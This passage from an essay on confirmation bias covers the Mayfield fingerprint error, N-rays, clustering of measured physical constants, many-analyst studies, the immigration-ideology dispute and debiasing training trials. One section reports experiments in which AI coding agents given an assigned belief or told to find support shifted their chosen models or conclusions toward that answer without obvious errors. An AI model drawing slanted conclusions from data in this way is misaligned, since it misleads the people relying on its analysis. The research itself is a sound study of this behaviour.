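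The error ended when the Spanish police named a better match, Daoud, on 19 May. Wieners said that his "heart sank" when he saw that Daoud's print matched the part that Mayfield's did not. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

### Which causes the investigation established

People proposed many causes for the mistake, and the Inspector General did not accept all of them.

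| Proposed cause | Inspector General's finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The two men's prints were unusually similar | Established | Ten features fitted both |
| Green read features back from Mayfield's print | Established | Five features did not exist, and he had changed earlier readings |
| Examiners relied on tiny details such as pores | Established | None of these details matched Daoud's print |
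| Examiners excused differences too easily | Established | They accepted explanations with little support |
| The laboratory dismissed the Spanish doubts | Established as a reason the error lasted | It restated its conclusion before asking for reasons |
| Massey knew Green's conclusion | Not established | Massey declined an interview, and Moses also made the mistake |
| The terrorism case put examiners under pressure | Not established | Green found no match for at least seven other prints from the same case |
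| Examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim | Not a cause of the first mistake, but probably helped it last | They learned this only afterwards |
| The FBI had a poor image of the print | Rejected | Examiners could identify Daoud from the same image |

An international panel of seven fingerprint experts studied the case in June 2004, and several members blamed the pressure and the checkers' knowledge of Green's result. The Inspector General had more time and more documents than the panel. But Moses's agreement is weak evidence that knowing Green's result did no harm, because he too knew the answer he was checking, even though he had no reason to fear contradicting a colleague at the FBI. The Inspector General still recommended better checks, and the FBI said it would introduce blind ones.

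### Rays that only some people could see

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Observers looked for the rays by eye in a dark room, watching for faint lines or slight changes in the brightness of a dim surface. They expected the surface to change when the rays reached it, and many reported that it did.

Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* counts roughly 300 papers on N-rays by 100 French scientists and doctors between 1903 and 1906. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, researchers reported that N-rays passed through wood and aluminium but not water, and a professor of medical physics reported that living and dead bodies emitted them. Many leading physicists outside France could not detect the rays.

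The rival explanation was that people were imagining the changes. Jeng notes that anyone who stares at a white surface in near darkness for long enough begins to see spots and lines. An observer who knew when the rays were supposed to be present could therefore report them at the right moments whether or not they existed. More reports of this kind did little to show which explanation was right, so someone had to hide from the observers what they were supposed to see.

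The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot claimed that an aluminium prism spread N-rays into a spectrum with bright and dark places less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark. The American Physical Society's *September 1904* reports that Blondlot went on describing the same pattern.

Wood then asked Blondlot and his assistant to use the rays to tell whether the edge of the prism pointed left or right. In his letter to *Nature*, reproduced in Kook Science's *N ray*, he wrote that they were wrong in all three trials and that they had blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would be wrong all three times with a probability of 1 in 8, compared with 1 in 1,000 for someone who could see the rays and answered correctly 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 125 in favour of guessing. Fatigue does make faint lights harder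 to see, but it can't easily explain how Blondlot saw a spectrum without a prism.

MIT Libraries (2011) credits Wood's letter with discrediting Blondlot and ending scientists' interest in N-rays. Their interest probably ended less suddenly, since Jeng reports that papers kept appearing until 1906 and that scientists took several years to reject the rays. Removing the prism tested only what people saw by eye, but Blondlot had also offered photographs as evidence. We also can't tell from the experiment whether Blondlot was misled by his expectations or by a wish to have made a great discovery.

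### Measurements that agree too well

Physicists who rely on instruments rather than judging by eye still have to decide when to stop looking for faults. In 1915 Albert Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected a value of 1 and got 1.02, with an uncertainty of 0.10, but the correct value is about 2.

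Around the same time, the American scientist Barnett got 2.0 in one set of experiments and 2.3 in another. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. Other groups later got values closer to 2. Jeng describes the historian Peter Galison's suggestion that Einstein and de Haas may have corrected faults that made their result too high and left alone those that made it too low. They could have done this without inventing data, by searching harder for faults whenever the answer looked wrong.

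The physicists Nichols and Hull measured the pressure of light and found that it agreed with theory to within 1%. Others later found several mistakes in their calculations, such as using logarithms to the wrong base, and the corrected result differed from theory by 10%. Jeng thinks Nichols and Hull would have checked their calculations more carefully if the mistakes had made the agreement worse instead of better.

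These examples might be unusual, so researchers have also examined long series of measurements. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) tested physicists' error bars, the ranges that show how far a measurement might be from the truth. If physicists judge their uncertainty correctly, a 98% range should miss the true value 2% of the time. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% missed. In seven other sets of measurements, between 7% and 57% missed.

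Error bars can be too narrow for reasons other than confirmation bias. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden observed that laboratories often estimate their error by repeating measurements under carefully controlled conditions. Repeated measurements will not reveal that a thermometer always reads two degrees too high. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, discusses a dilemma that physicists face when they state an uncertainty. A wide range is safer but less precise, so some narrow ranges may reflect a deliberate choice.

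In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. For example, results of 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20, and their combined uncertainty is the square root of 3² + 4², or 5, so they disagree by four times their combined uncertainty. The table shows how often measurements disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty.

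| Measurements | Share that disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories that did not know what result to expect | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 2.0% |
| Expected if errors followed a normal distribution | 0.00006% |

Large disagreements were most common among laboratories that had no expected value and had not seen each other's results. Confirmation bias is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that error bars are too narrow. It may even have drawn results in physics and medicine closer together, making the figures for these fields look better than they should, although the fields also measure different things in different ways.

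### Results that cluster around an accepted value

When error bars are too narrow, results are more spread out than the error bars predict. Results that are too close together are a better sign that scientists were influenced by what they expected. Henrion and Fischhoff found one such case in comparisons between the official American standard for the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and its theoretical definition. Everybody knew that the ratio should be exactly one if the calibration was right. Given the error bars, there was only about a 1 in 200 chance that the results would fall so close to one.

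Measurements of the speed of light, plotted by year, stayed near one value for many years and then jumped to another, often far outside the earlier error bars. This happened twice. Anyone who trusted the agreement between measurements just before a jump would have been badly misled.

Astronomers may have done something similar with the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near our own. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) examines results published after a team using the Hubble Space Telescope settled on a value in 2001. The later results were closer to that value than expected from their uncertainties. Calculating the distance requires choosing among several reasonable inputs, and astronomers can easily, without realising it, choose ones that give the popular answer.

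Scientists who use the same method may share its faults, and then their results will agree even without bias towards an expected answer. Bailey found that physics measurements agree better when they appear close together in time, which could be because of shared methods or shared expectations. We can't tell which from the published values alone.

### Did the charge of the electron creep upwards?

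In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman described an error of this kind in measurements of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan had measured the charge by watching drops of oil, but his value was slightly too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Feynman said that later experimenters got values a little higher than Millikan's, then a little higher again, until they reached the right one. He said they looked for reasons to reject results far above Millikan's and looked less hard for errors in results close to his.

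Almost all of the change in the historical values of the electron's charge came within about a decade. In 1913 Millikan put the charge at about 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a slightly lower value, 1.591. By 1941 he was recommending 1.602, which is also today's value to three decimal places. This looks more like the sudden jumps in the measured speed of light than a slow climb, and *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* describes the same stepwise pattern for many constants.

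Physicists also disagreed openly. Around 1930, some of them measured the electron's charge by a different method, using X-rays and crystals, and published values well above Millikan's. Others then remeasured the viscosity of air and found the mistake. Some experimenters may still have thrown away high results, as Feynman described, and those results would be missing from the published record. But the published values do not show the gradual rise that made his story famous.

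Millikan's notebooks are better evidence of selective treatment. He wrote that his paper included every drop he studied over 60 consecutive days, but Jeng reports that he left some out. He excluded some because the equipment had plainly failed or the drops did not pass his consistency checks, but he discarded a few others only because their charge was too far from what he expected. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) accepts that physicists must reject bad measurements, but warns that doing so carelessly can create false agreement. It also describes a check that the philosopher Charles Peirce discussed in 1878, which is to compare values of a constant that different people obtained from different phenomena. The X-ray measurements provided this check on Millikan's value.

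### What case histories leave out

Laboratory experiments are usually too short to show how an error develops over weeks. In the Mayfield case, investigators could trace how the fingerprint examiners began with a real resemblance, then saw similarities that weren't there, explained away the differences, and replied confidently to critics. Such records can show that this sequence happens in serious work, but not how often, because nobody would have investigated the examiners' markings if the print had been Mayfield's.

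Ken Smith, a member of the international panel, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about wrong fingerprint identifications. He recalled between 25 and 30 errors, all but one of which began with a computer search. These figures don't show how much riskier searches are than other methods. If 95% of all identifications began with a search, about 95% of the errors would too, even if searches were no riskier. To compare the risks, we would also need to know how many *correct* identifications came from searches. There is still good reason to be careful with searches, because they pick out lookalikes.

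The same is true of Green's changes to his markings. Examiners may often change their reading of a blurred print after seeing a clear one, and they may usually be right. We know four of Green's changes were mistakes only because the Spanish police found Daoud. The studies of physical constants are less open to this objection, because Henrion and Fischhoff, like Bailey, examined many measurements, not just notorious failures. All three could estimate how often error bars were too narrow, but not how often bias was the reason.

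Knowing the outcome also makes a mistake look more obvious. FBI rules did not require examiners to write down the differences they noticed, so the Inspector General had to rely on what the examiners remembered after learning of their error. Differences that seemed apparent to reviewers afterwards had been less obvious to examiners working under pressure. Similarly, Blondlot's talk of fatigue sounds absurd to anyone who already knows that N-rays don't exist.

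Collections of famous errors also tend to omit wrong expectations that people soon gave up. Until 1956 nearly all physicists expected the laws of nature to work the same way in mirror image. That year Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested this for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then lined up the spins of radioactive cobalt nuclei and found that more electrons came out in one direction than in the other, which mirror symmetry did not allow. A second team soon found a similar effect in other particles. Wolfgang Pauli, one of the leading physicists of the time, was ready to bet on mirror symmetry in mid-January 1957 and accepted that he was wrong by the end of the month.

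## Studies in which many research teams analyse the same data

In a *many-analyst study*, several teams receive the same data and the same question, and work without seeing each other's results. Any differences in their answers must come from how they analysed the data, whereas scientists who publish different results may have collected different data. If the organisers ask the teams beforehand what they believe, they can check whether those beliefs predict the answers.

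### How the same data can support opposite answers

Suppose a company has the new driver on 400 servers and the old driver on another 400. Some servers are busy and some are quiet.

| Servers that crashed | New driver | Old driver |
|---|---|---|
| Busy servers | 60 of 300 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Quiet servers | 4 of 100 (4%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| All servers | 64 of 400 (16%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

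One engineer compares all the servers together and concludes that the new driver causes crashes. Another analyses busy and quiet servers separately and finds the new driver slightly safer in both groups.

The second engineer is right if the company installed the new driver on its busiest servers first, because busy servers crash more often with either driver. But if the new driver makes the servers busy, comparing only equally busy servers hides the harm the driver does. The table doesn't show which happened, so both analyses are defensible. An engineer who already suspects the driver may stop after the first analysis.

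### Red cards and brain scans

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players and every referee they had played under in their careers. Teams had to decide, for example, whether to account for a player's club or league, which was awkward because the records gave his current club rather than the one he played for when he got the card.

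The teams reported their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the darkest-skinned players were as likely to get a red card as the lightest-skinned, and a ratio of 2 means their odds were twice as high. Estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players, and nine found no significant difference.

The organisers asked the analysts at several stages how strongly they believed the hypothesis. These beliefs did not explain the differences in results, and neither did the analysts' expertise or other analysts' ratings of their methods. But 29 teams are too few to rule out a moderate influence. If beliefs and results had a true correlation of 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time.

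In a larger study, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, no two teams prepared the images the same way, and this affected their conclusions. The organisers tried to explain the differences by factors such as the teams' software and peer ratings, with little success. The study is good evidence that analysts' choices affect their conclusions, but not that their expectations guide those choices.

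### Immigration and support for welfare

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used surveys from up to 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and health care. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then submitted a plan for its own analysis before running it. All the researchers who finished became co-authors whatever they found, so they did not need a striking result.

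Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates could not be distinguished from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 17% were significantly positive. Some of this spread came from teams answering slightly different questions. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) points out that the data included at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, and that immigration might affect support for housing differently from support for pensions.

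Breznau and colleagues had asked the participating researchers about their attitudes to immigration and whether they believed the hypothesis. Neither predicted the results. Breznau and colleagues also recorded 107 features of the teams and their methods, but about 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

### Did the researchers' politics affect their results?

Nate Breznau, who led that study, later reached a different conclusion from the same data with the economist George Borjas. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers that 158 researchers in the 71 teams gave before the analysis began. These researchers had rated whether their country should relax its immigration laws or make them tougher, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if most of its members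 answered 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if even one member answered 1 or 2.

In the table, a negative estimate means immigration reduces support for social programmes. For comparison, the middle 80% of all estimates ran from −0.071 to 0.052. The peer ratings are on a standardised scale, where higher is better.

| | Pro-immigration | Moderate | Anti-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 31 | 31 | 9 |
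| Average estimate | 0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Average peer rating | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The average estimates differed only slightly, in the direction one would expect from the teams' politics. The difference was clearer among statistically significant results. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were significantly negative and 3.7% significantly positive, compared with 2.8% and 5.9% for pro-immigration teams.

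Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for team size, experience and academic discipline, because sociologists and economists, for example, learn different methods and may also differ in their politics. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085, almost entirely because of the adjustment for discipline. If politics made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

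They argued that the 2022 study had missed this effect because its main analysis adjusted for the teams' methods. Suppose that engineers who suspect the driver always compare all the servers, and the others always separate busy servers from quiet ones. Among engineers who used the same method, suspicion would then seem to make no difference to their results, although it had determined which method they used. This is a good reason not to adjust for methods. But the 2022 study had also looked for a correlation without any adjustment, and found none.

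To see how politics might have affected the results, Borjas and Breznau looked at five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by how many arrive each year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

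The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each combination and found that differences in the teams' choice of combination accounted for 68% of the gap. This figure may be too high because only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so those averages came entirely from those teams' results.

Other researchers in the project had rated each team's methods from a description, without knowing who the team was or what it had found. They gave teams with moderate views the highest ratings. Borjas and Breznau took this as a sign that strong views had led to worse research, but noted that the reviewers may just have preferred conventional methods, which are not always the best.

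If the gap is real, it seems to come from what researchers wanted to be true, not only what they expected, because it remained after Borjas and Breznau accounted for how strongly each team had believed the hypothesis. But it isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration would want. A commenter on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

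The researchers' politics were also not randomly assigned, and the project was not designed to test their influence. Some researchers may have hidden their opposition to immigration because they knew the organisers would see their answers. Borjas and Breznau acknowledged these limits and described their evidence as exploratory.

### The reanalysis and the reply

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but concluded that they did not show ideological bias. Their main objection concerned the adjustment for discipline, which in effect compares each team only with teams from similar backgrounds. Four teams were each the only team in their category, so they did not affect the estimate. Their 80 data points went against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that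 these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Auspurg and Brüderl called this a coding error. They also objected that Borjas and Breznau had constructed the outcome and weighted the models differently from the 2022 study. Using the 2022 study's choices also made the effect statistically insignificant.

An adjustment rarely turns a weak relationship into a strong one, but this can happen for good reasons. If a new driver were much safer than the old one but ran mostly on busy servers, the two might have the same overall crash rate, and an engineer would see the difference only by separating busy servers from quiet ones. That engineer could explain why busy servers distort the comparison, but Auspurg and Brüderl complained that Borjas and Breznau had not explained why differences between disciplines would hide an effect of ideology.

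Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied that there was a coding error and said that nothing in the critique required them to change their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) added that their critics had checked more than ten studies and never found one robust, and argued that this suggested the critics were biased themselves. Bias could explain that record, but so could a tendency to check studies that look weak. Even if the critics are biased, that doesn't answer the point about the four teams.

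Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found an effect in only three, all of which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model or close variants of it. Such counts depend on which versions researchers think are worth including. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) argued in *Reply to Auspurg*, part of an earlier exchange about a different paper, that researchers often disagree about which models are justified.

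The two sides also used looser standards for significance than most researchers. *The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, criticised Borjas and Breznau for marking results as significant if they had up to a 10% probability of arising by chance, and up to 20% in their reply, when the usual limit is 5%. Their main result meets the 5% limit, but only with their preferred adjustments.

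The dispute is unresolved. A conclusion that depends on the treatment of the four teams is weak evidence that politics affected the results, even if that treatment was correct. But the loss of statistical significance doesn't show that politics had no effect, because even a fairly large effect would be hard to detect with only nine anti-immigration teams.

### AI analysts with assigned beliefs

Nobody can randomly assign political views to researchers, and the immigration project has no record of the analyses that teams tried and discarded. Some researchers have therefore repeated the experiment with AI agents, which are programs that can write and run their own analyses.

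Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents a short paragraph stating either a pro- or an anti-immigration belief and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 models in ten rounds, then chose one to report. Among the analyses that passed a check for major errors, the gap between the two sides was 0.020, compared with 0.028 among the human teams with a clear view. When the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes to welfare, a gap of 0.008 remained.

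In the first round, the anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose which model to report. Agents on both sides saw that simple models gave mostly negative estimates. An anti-immigration agent took this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent attributed the estimates to differences between countries and decided to look at changes within each country instead. That was a reasonable next step, but the anti-immigration agent had just as much reason to take it.

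Readers could not easily have spotted the problem from the final reports. Miao and colleagues showed summaries of 40 analyses, on immigration and three other subjects, to people with advanced training in statistics. Most reviewers found no major error in 31 of the analyses.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result with the same immigration question. Giving agents an anti-immigration belief changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. However, when the researchers told one of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. The estimates hardly changed, so the agent drew a different conclusion from similar numbers.

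One possible reason for the disagreement is that Miao and colleagues made each agent pick a single statistical model, which gave it more opportunity to select a welcome result, while Claude Code reported an average of 53 models per run in the other study. The two teams also used different AI models and instructions. A third study, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), found that changing an AI analyst's assigned persona shifted its results. These experiments show that a stated belief can influence an analysis without producing obvious mistakes. But an agent told what to believe may be acting out a role, so the experiments can't show whether the human teams' beliefs influenced their analyses in the same way.

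### Why published effects shrink when others repeat the work

If researchers often choose analyses that give the answer they expect, published effects should be too large, and should shrink when others repeat the studies with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For 151 of the claims, or 55%, the replication found a statistically significant result in the same direction. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

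Confirmation bias could have caused this, if the original researchers looked harder for mistakes when an expected effect failed to appear.

But the same thing can happen when nobody is biased towards any hypothesis. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and many teams each study 100 people. Chance will make some results too high and others too low. With 100 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.20 to be statistically significant, and roughly one team in six will find a positive correlation that large. If journals publish only those results, the typical published correlation will be about 0.24, even if every team chose its analysis in advance and carried it out perfectly. When someone repeats one of the published studies, the result will usually be closer to 0.10.

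Journals seem to favour positive results, as in the experiment where reviewers recommended the same paper more often when it reported that the treatment made a difference. Scientists who know this have a career incentive to keep analysing until they find a significant result, whether or not they believe it. The replication project tested only claims of positive results, so chance was more likely to have inflated the estimates it tested than to have reduced them.

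Some of the original claims may also be true, since a replication can fail by chance or because it differed from the original study in a way that mattered. To find out how much of the shrinkage comes from confirmation bias, researchers would need to know what the original scientists expected and which analyses they discarded. Unless the scientists preregistered their studies, there is usually no public record of either.

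## Trials of training and instructions for individuals

### Asking people to consider the opposite

The easiest remedy for confirmation bias would be to ask people to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared this with a more specific request in experiments with 150 participants in all. In one experiment, people judged new evidence on a social issue, much as in the 1979 death-penalty experiment, and in another they tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider the opposite. For someone reading a study, the second instruction meant asking themselves whether they would have judged its methods the same way if it had found the reverse.

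In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also reduced bias, without any instruction to consider it. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, report that asking people to be unbiased did not reduce bias at all. People who judge evidence unfairly usually think they are already being fair, so the request gives them nothing new to do. An engineer who suspects the new driver can agree to be objective and carry on as before, but asking "Would I trust this log if it had cleared the driver?" makes that harder.

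People may also need a reason to make the effort. Hirt and Markman describe a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio that used the same kind of task as the death-penalty experiment. Participants showed no biased assimilation if they expected the researchers to compare their judgements with those of an expert panel and expected to have to justify them to other participants. So a wish to be accurate can sometimes be enough, even if a polite request for fairness doesn't create that wish.

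The instruction helps readers check whether they have found a real flaw in a study or only dislike its result, although Bayes' rule allows their trust in a study to depend on what it found.

### Explaining a different outcome

Explaining a claim tends to make people believe it more, so explaining a rival claim might undo the effect. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes how the psychologist Craig Anderson tested this in 1982 with the invented firefighters from his earlier work. People explained why risk-takers make better firefighters, or worse ones, and then learned that the data were fictitious. Some also explained the opposite relationship, which weakened their belief in the first one, although they still leaned towards it.

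Anderson had another group describe both possible relationships before seeing any data, and this worked equally well. Before opening the logs, the engineer could similarly write down how the driver might cause the crashes and how something else might.

Hirt and Markman tested whether the second explanation had to be the opposite of the first. They gave 307 students information about two firefighters that showed no relationship between taking risks and success. Students who then explained why risk-takers succeed estimated the correlation at 0.65, on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who explained why cautious people succeed estimated it at −0.17, and those who explained nothing at 0.32. The estimates of students who gave two different explanations averaged between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they gave. Explaining why risk-taking makes no difference worked as well as explaining the opposite.

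Counter-explanation only removed the effect of the students' first explanation. The information they had read showed no relationship, but they still estimated a correlation of about 0.3, presumably because they already thought that firefighters need to take risks.

In another experiment, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in a division. Most then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some also explained how another team might.

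| Teams whose victory people explained | Average estimate of the Expos' chance of coming first |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that almost nobody expected to win, and explaining how they might win made little difference. Explaining a plausible rival's victory led people to consider other teams too. They ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, even though the researchers had not asked most of them to explain a Phillies victory. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

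Hirt and Markman suggest that when people struggle to explain an alternative, they may conclude that the alternatives are weak and become more attached to their first idea. If so, asking for a long list of alternatives could backfire. An engineer who suspects the driver and has to name ten other causes of a crash will probably run out of plausible ones, and may take the weakness of the last few as a sign that the driver is to blame. Asking for one or two serious alternatives would be safer.

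Litchfield and Fan gave participants a case in which the manager of about 100 burger restaurants complained that employees were stealing food. Participants who offered more than one explanation were more willing to delay acting while they looked for information. But the researchers also found signs that having several good explanations made people complacent, so that they felt they needed less data.

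### A game and a video

These instructions work while someone is there to give them. Training is meant to change how people test their ideas later, without reminders.

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a computer game and a video, funded by an American agency that supports research for the intelligence services. In the game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out confirmation bias and two other biases. After each level, experts explain the biases, and players get feedback on their decisions and practise on new problems. One kind of problem concerns a cake that turned out well with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. Players learn to test whether the honey was responsible by replacing only the honey and keeping the other two. The video defines the same biases, shows actors committing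 them and gives advice, but has no practice or feedback.

The researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to the game or the video. Of these, 243 completed the training and the tests the same day, and 196 took another test online eight weeks later. The table shows how far confirmation bias fell from its level before training, in standard deviations.

| | Immediately after training | Eight weeks later |
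|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 |

These figures probably overstate the training's effect, because everyone received some training and people can improve just by taking similar tests again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later they were also less biased, but they had improved less than people who had played games.

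Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the game worked better than the video because it included feedback and practice problems. Practice from taking the tests can't explain the difference, since both groups took them. But the extra time may explain part of it, because the game took about an hour and the video only half an hour.

The tests covered six forms of confirmation bias, only three of which the game taught. Eight weeks later, players had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the forms the game had not taught and by 0.24 on those it had, so they had evidently done more than memorise the answers to particular puzzles. But all six forms were measured by a test of bias, and people who know they are taking such a test may be more careful than they are at work.

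Immediately after training, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising the biases, while people who had played the game scored 59. But the game's players showed less bias in their own answers. An organisation that tests whether its staff can define confirmation bias may therefore learn little about whether they avoid it.

### A decision modelled on the Challenger launch

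In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the game affects decisions when people don't know that they are being tested for bias. They studied 290 graduate business students in Paris who had all signed up for the game. When the students had to solve a business case in one of their courses, some had already played the game and others had not. The students had no reason to connect the two, because different staff ran them and the case did not appear in the course outline.

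The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after lift-off on a cold morning in 1986. Each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. Racing looked profitable if the engine was unlikely to fail. One graph of the temperatures at which the engine had failed showed no clear pattern by itself. Another graph showed the races in which the engine had not failed. Students who compared the two could see that failure was almost certain in the cold, so the right decision was to withdraw.

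| | Raced (wrong) | Withdrew (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Played the game before the case | 107 of 182 (58.8%) | 75 of 182 (41.2%) |
| Had not yet played | 78 of 108 (72.2%) | 30 of 108 (27.8%) |

The published paper reports that trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the abstract on the Association for Psychological Science's website gives 19%. The students' decisions support the lower figure: 72.2% of untrained students chose wrongly, and the rate among trained students was 13.4 percentage points lower, a 19% reduction. No usual way of comparing the two groups gives 29%, so it is probably a misprint. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who benefited, and called it low. If the game caused the difference, it would correct about 13 wrong decisions per 100 students. Given the number of students in the study, the true figure could plausibly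 be from about 2 to 24.

The game may not have caused the whole difference, because students chose their own sessions and those who booked early may have been more careful people. They scored slightly higher on a short test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for the students' grades, and the difference remained. They also analyzed separately the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case, since those who booked just before it were probably much like those who booked just after. In this group, 48% of the trained students raced, compared with 73% of the untrained ones. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, although random assignment would have been better and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

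It is less clear that the trained students reasoned better. In their written answers they gave fewer reasons for racing than untrained students did (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more reasons against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, which was the key to the right answer. They may just have become warier of a tempting plan. Sellier and colleagues considered this and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that this did not account for the difference in their choices. Still, withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the right one. A case in which the evidence favoured racing would show whether the game teaches people to weigh evidence or only to be cautious.

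### Risk analysts who all received the training

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues used the racing case to train 71 experts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with 118 master's students. The training was a 15-minute lecture on biases and a group discussion of the case. Before and after it, participants answered questions that measured confirmation bias directly, by asking which cards they would turn over to test a rule and how they would find out what had caused something. Some questions were about national risks and others about everyday subjects.

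Both groups gave fewer biased answers after the training, and the analysts improved about as much as the students. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so practice could explain the improvement. The timing could also explain it, because people answered the second set of questions just after a lesson on the dangers of looking only for confirmation. An easier second set can't explain it, because half the participants answered the two sets in the opposite order. Only 56 of the analysts completed both sets, partly because some had to leave for work.

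After the training, the analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average, and most people in both groups still believed that they were less biased than others. The study did not follow the analysts back to their jobs, so we don't know whether their risk assessments changed.

The comparison between analysts and students may be more informative than the before-and-after comparison. The researchers had expected the analysts to do better only on questions about national risks, but they also did better on everyday subjects. This result is a little more encouraging about the value of experience than most of the forensic studies. But the analysts were on average 20 years older than the students and much more likely to have heard of cognitive biases. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for both differences, though the groups may have differed in other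 ways.

### What reviews of many trials found

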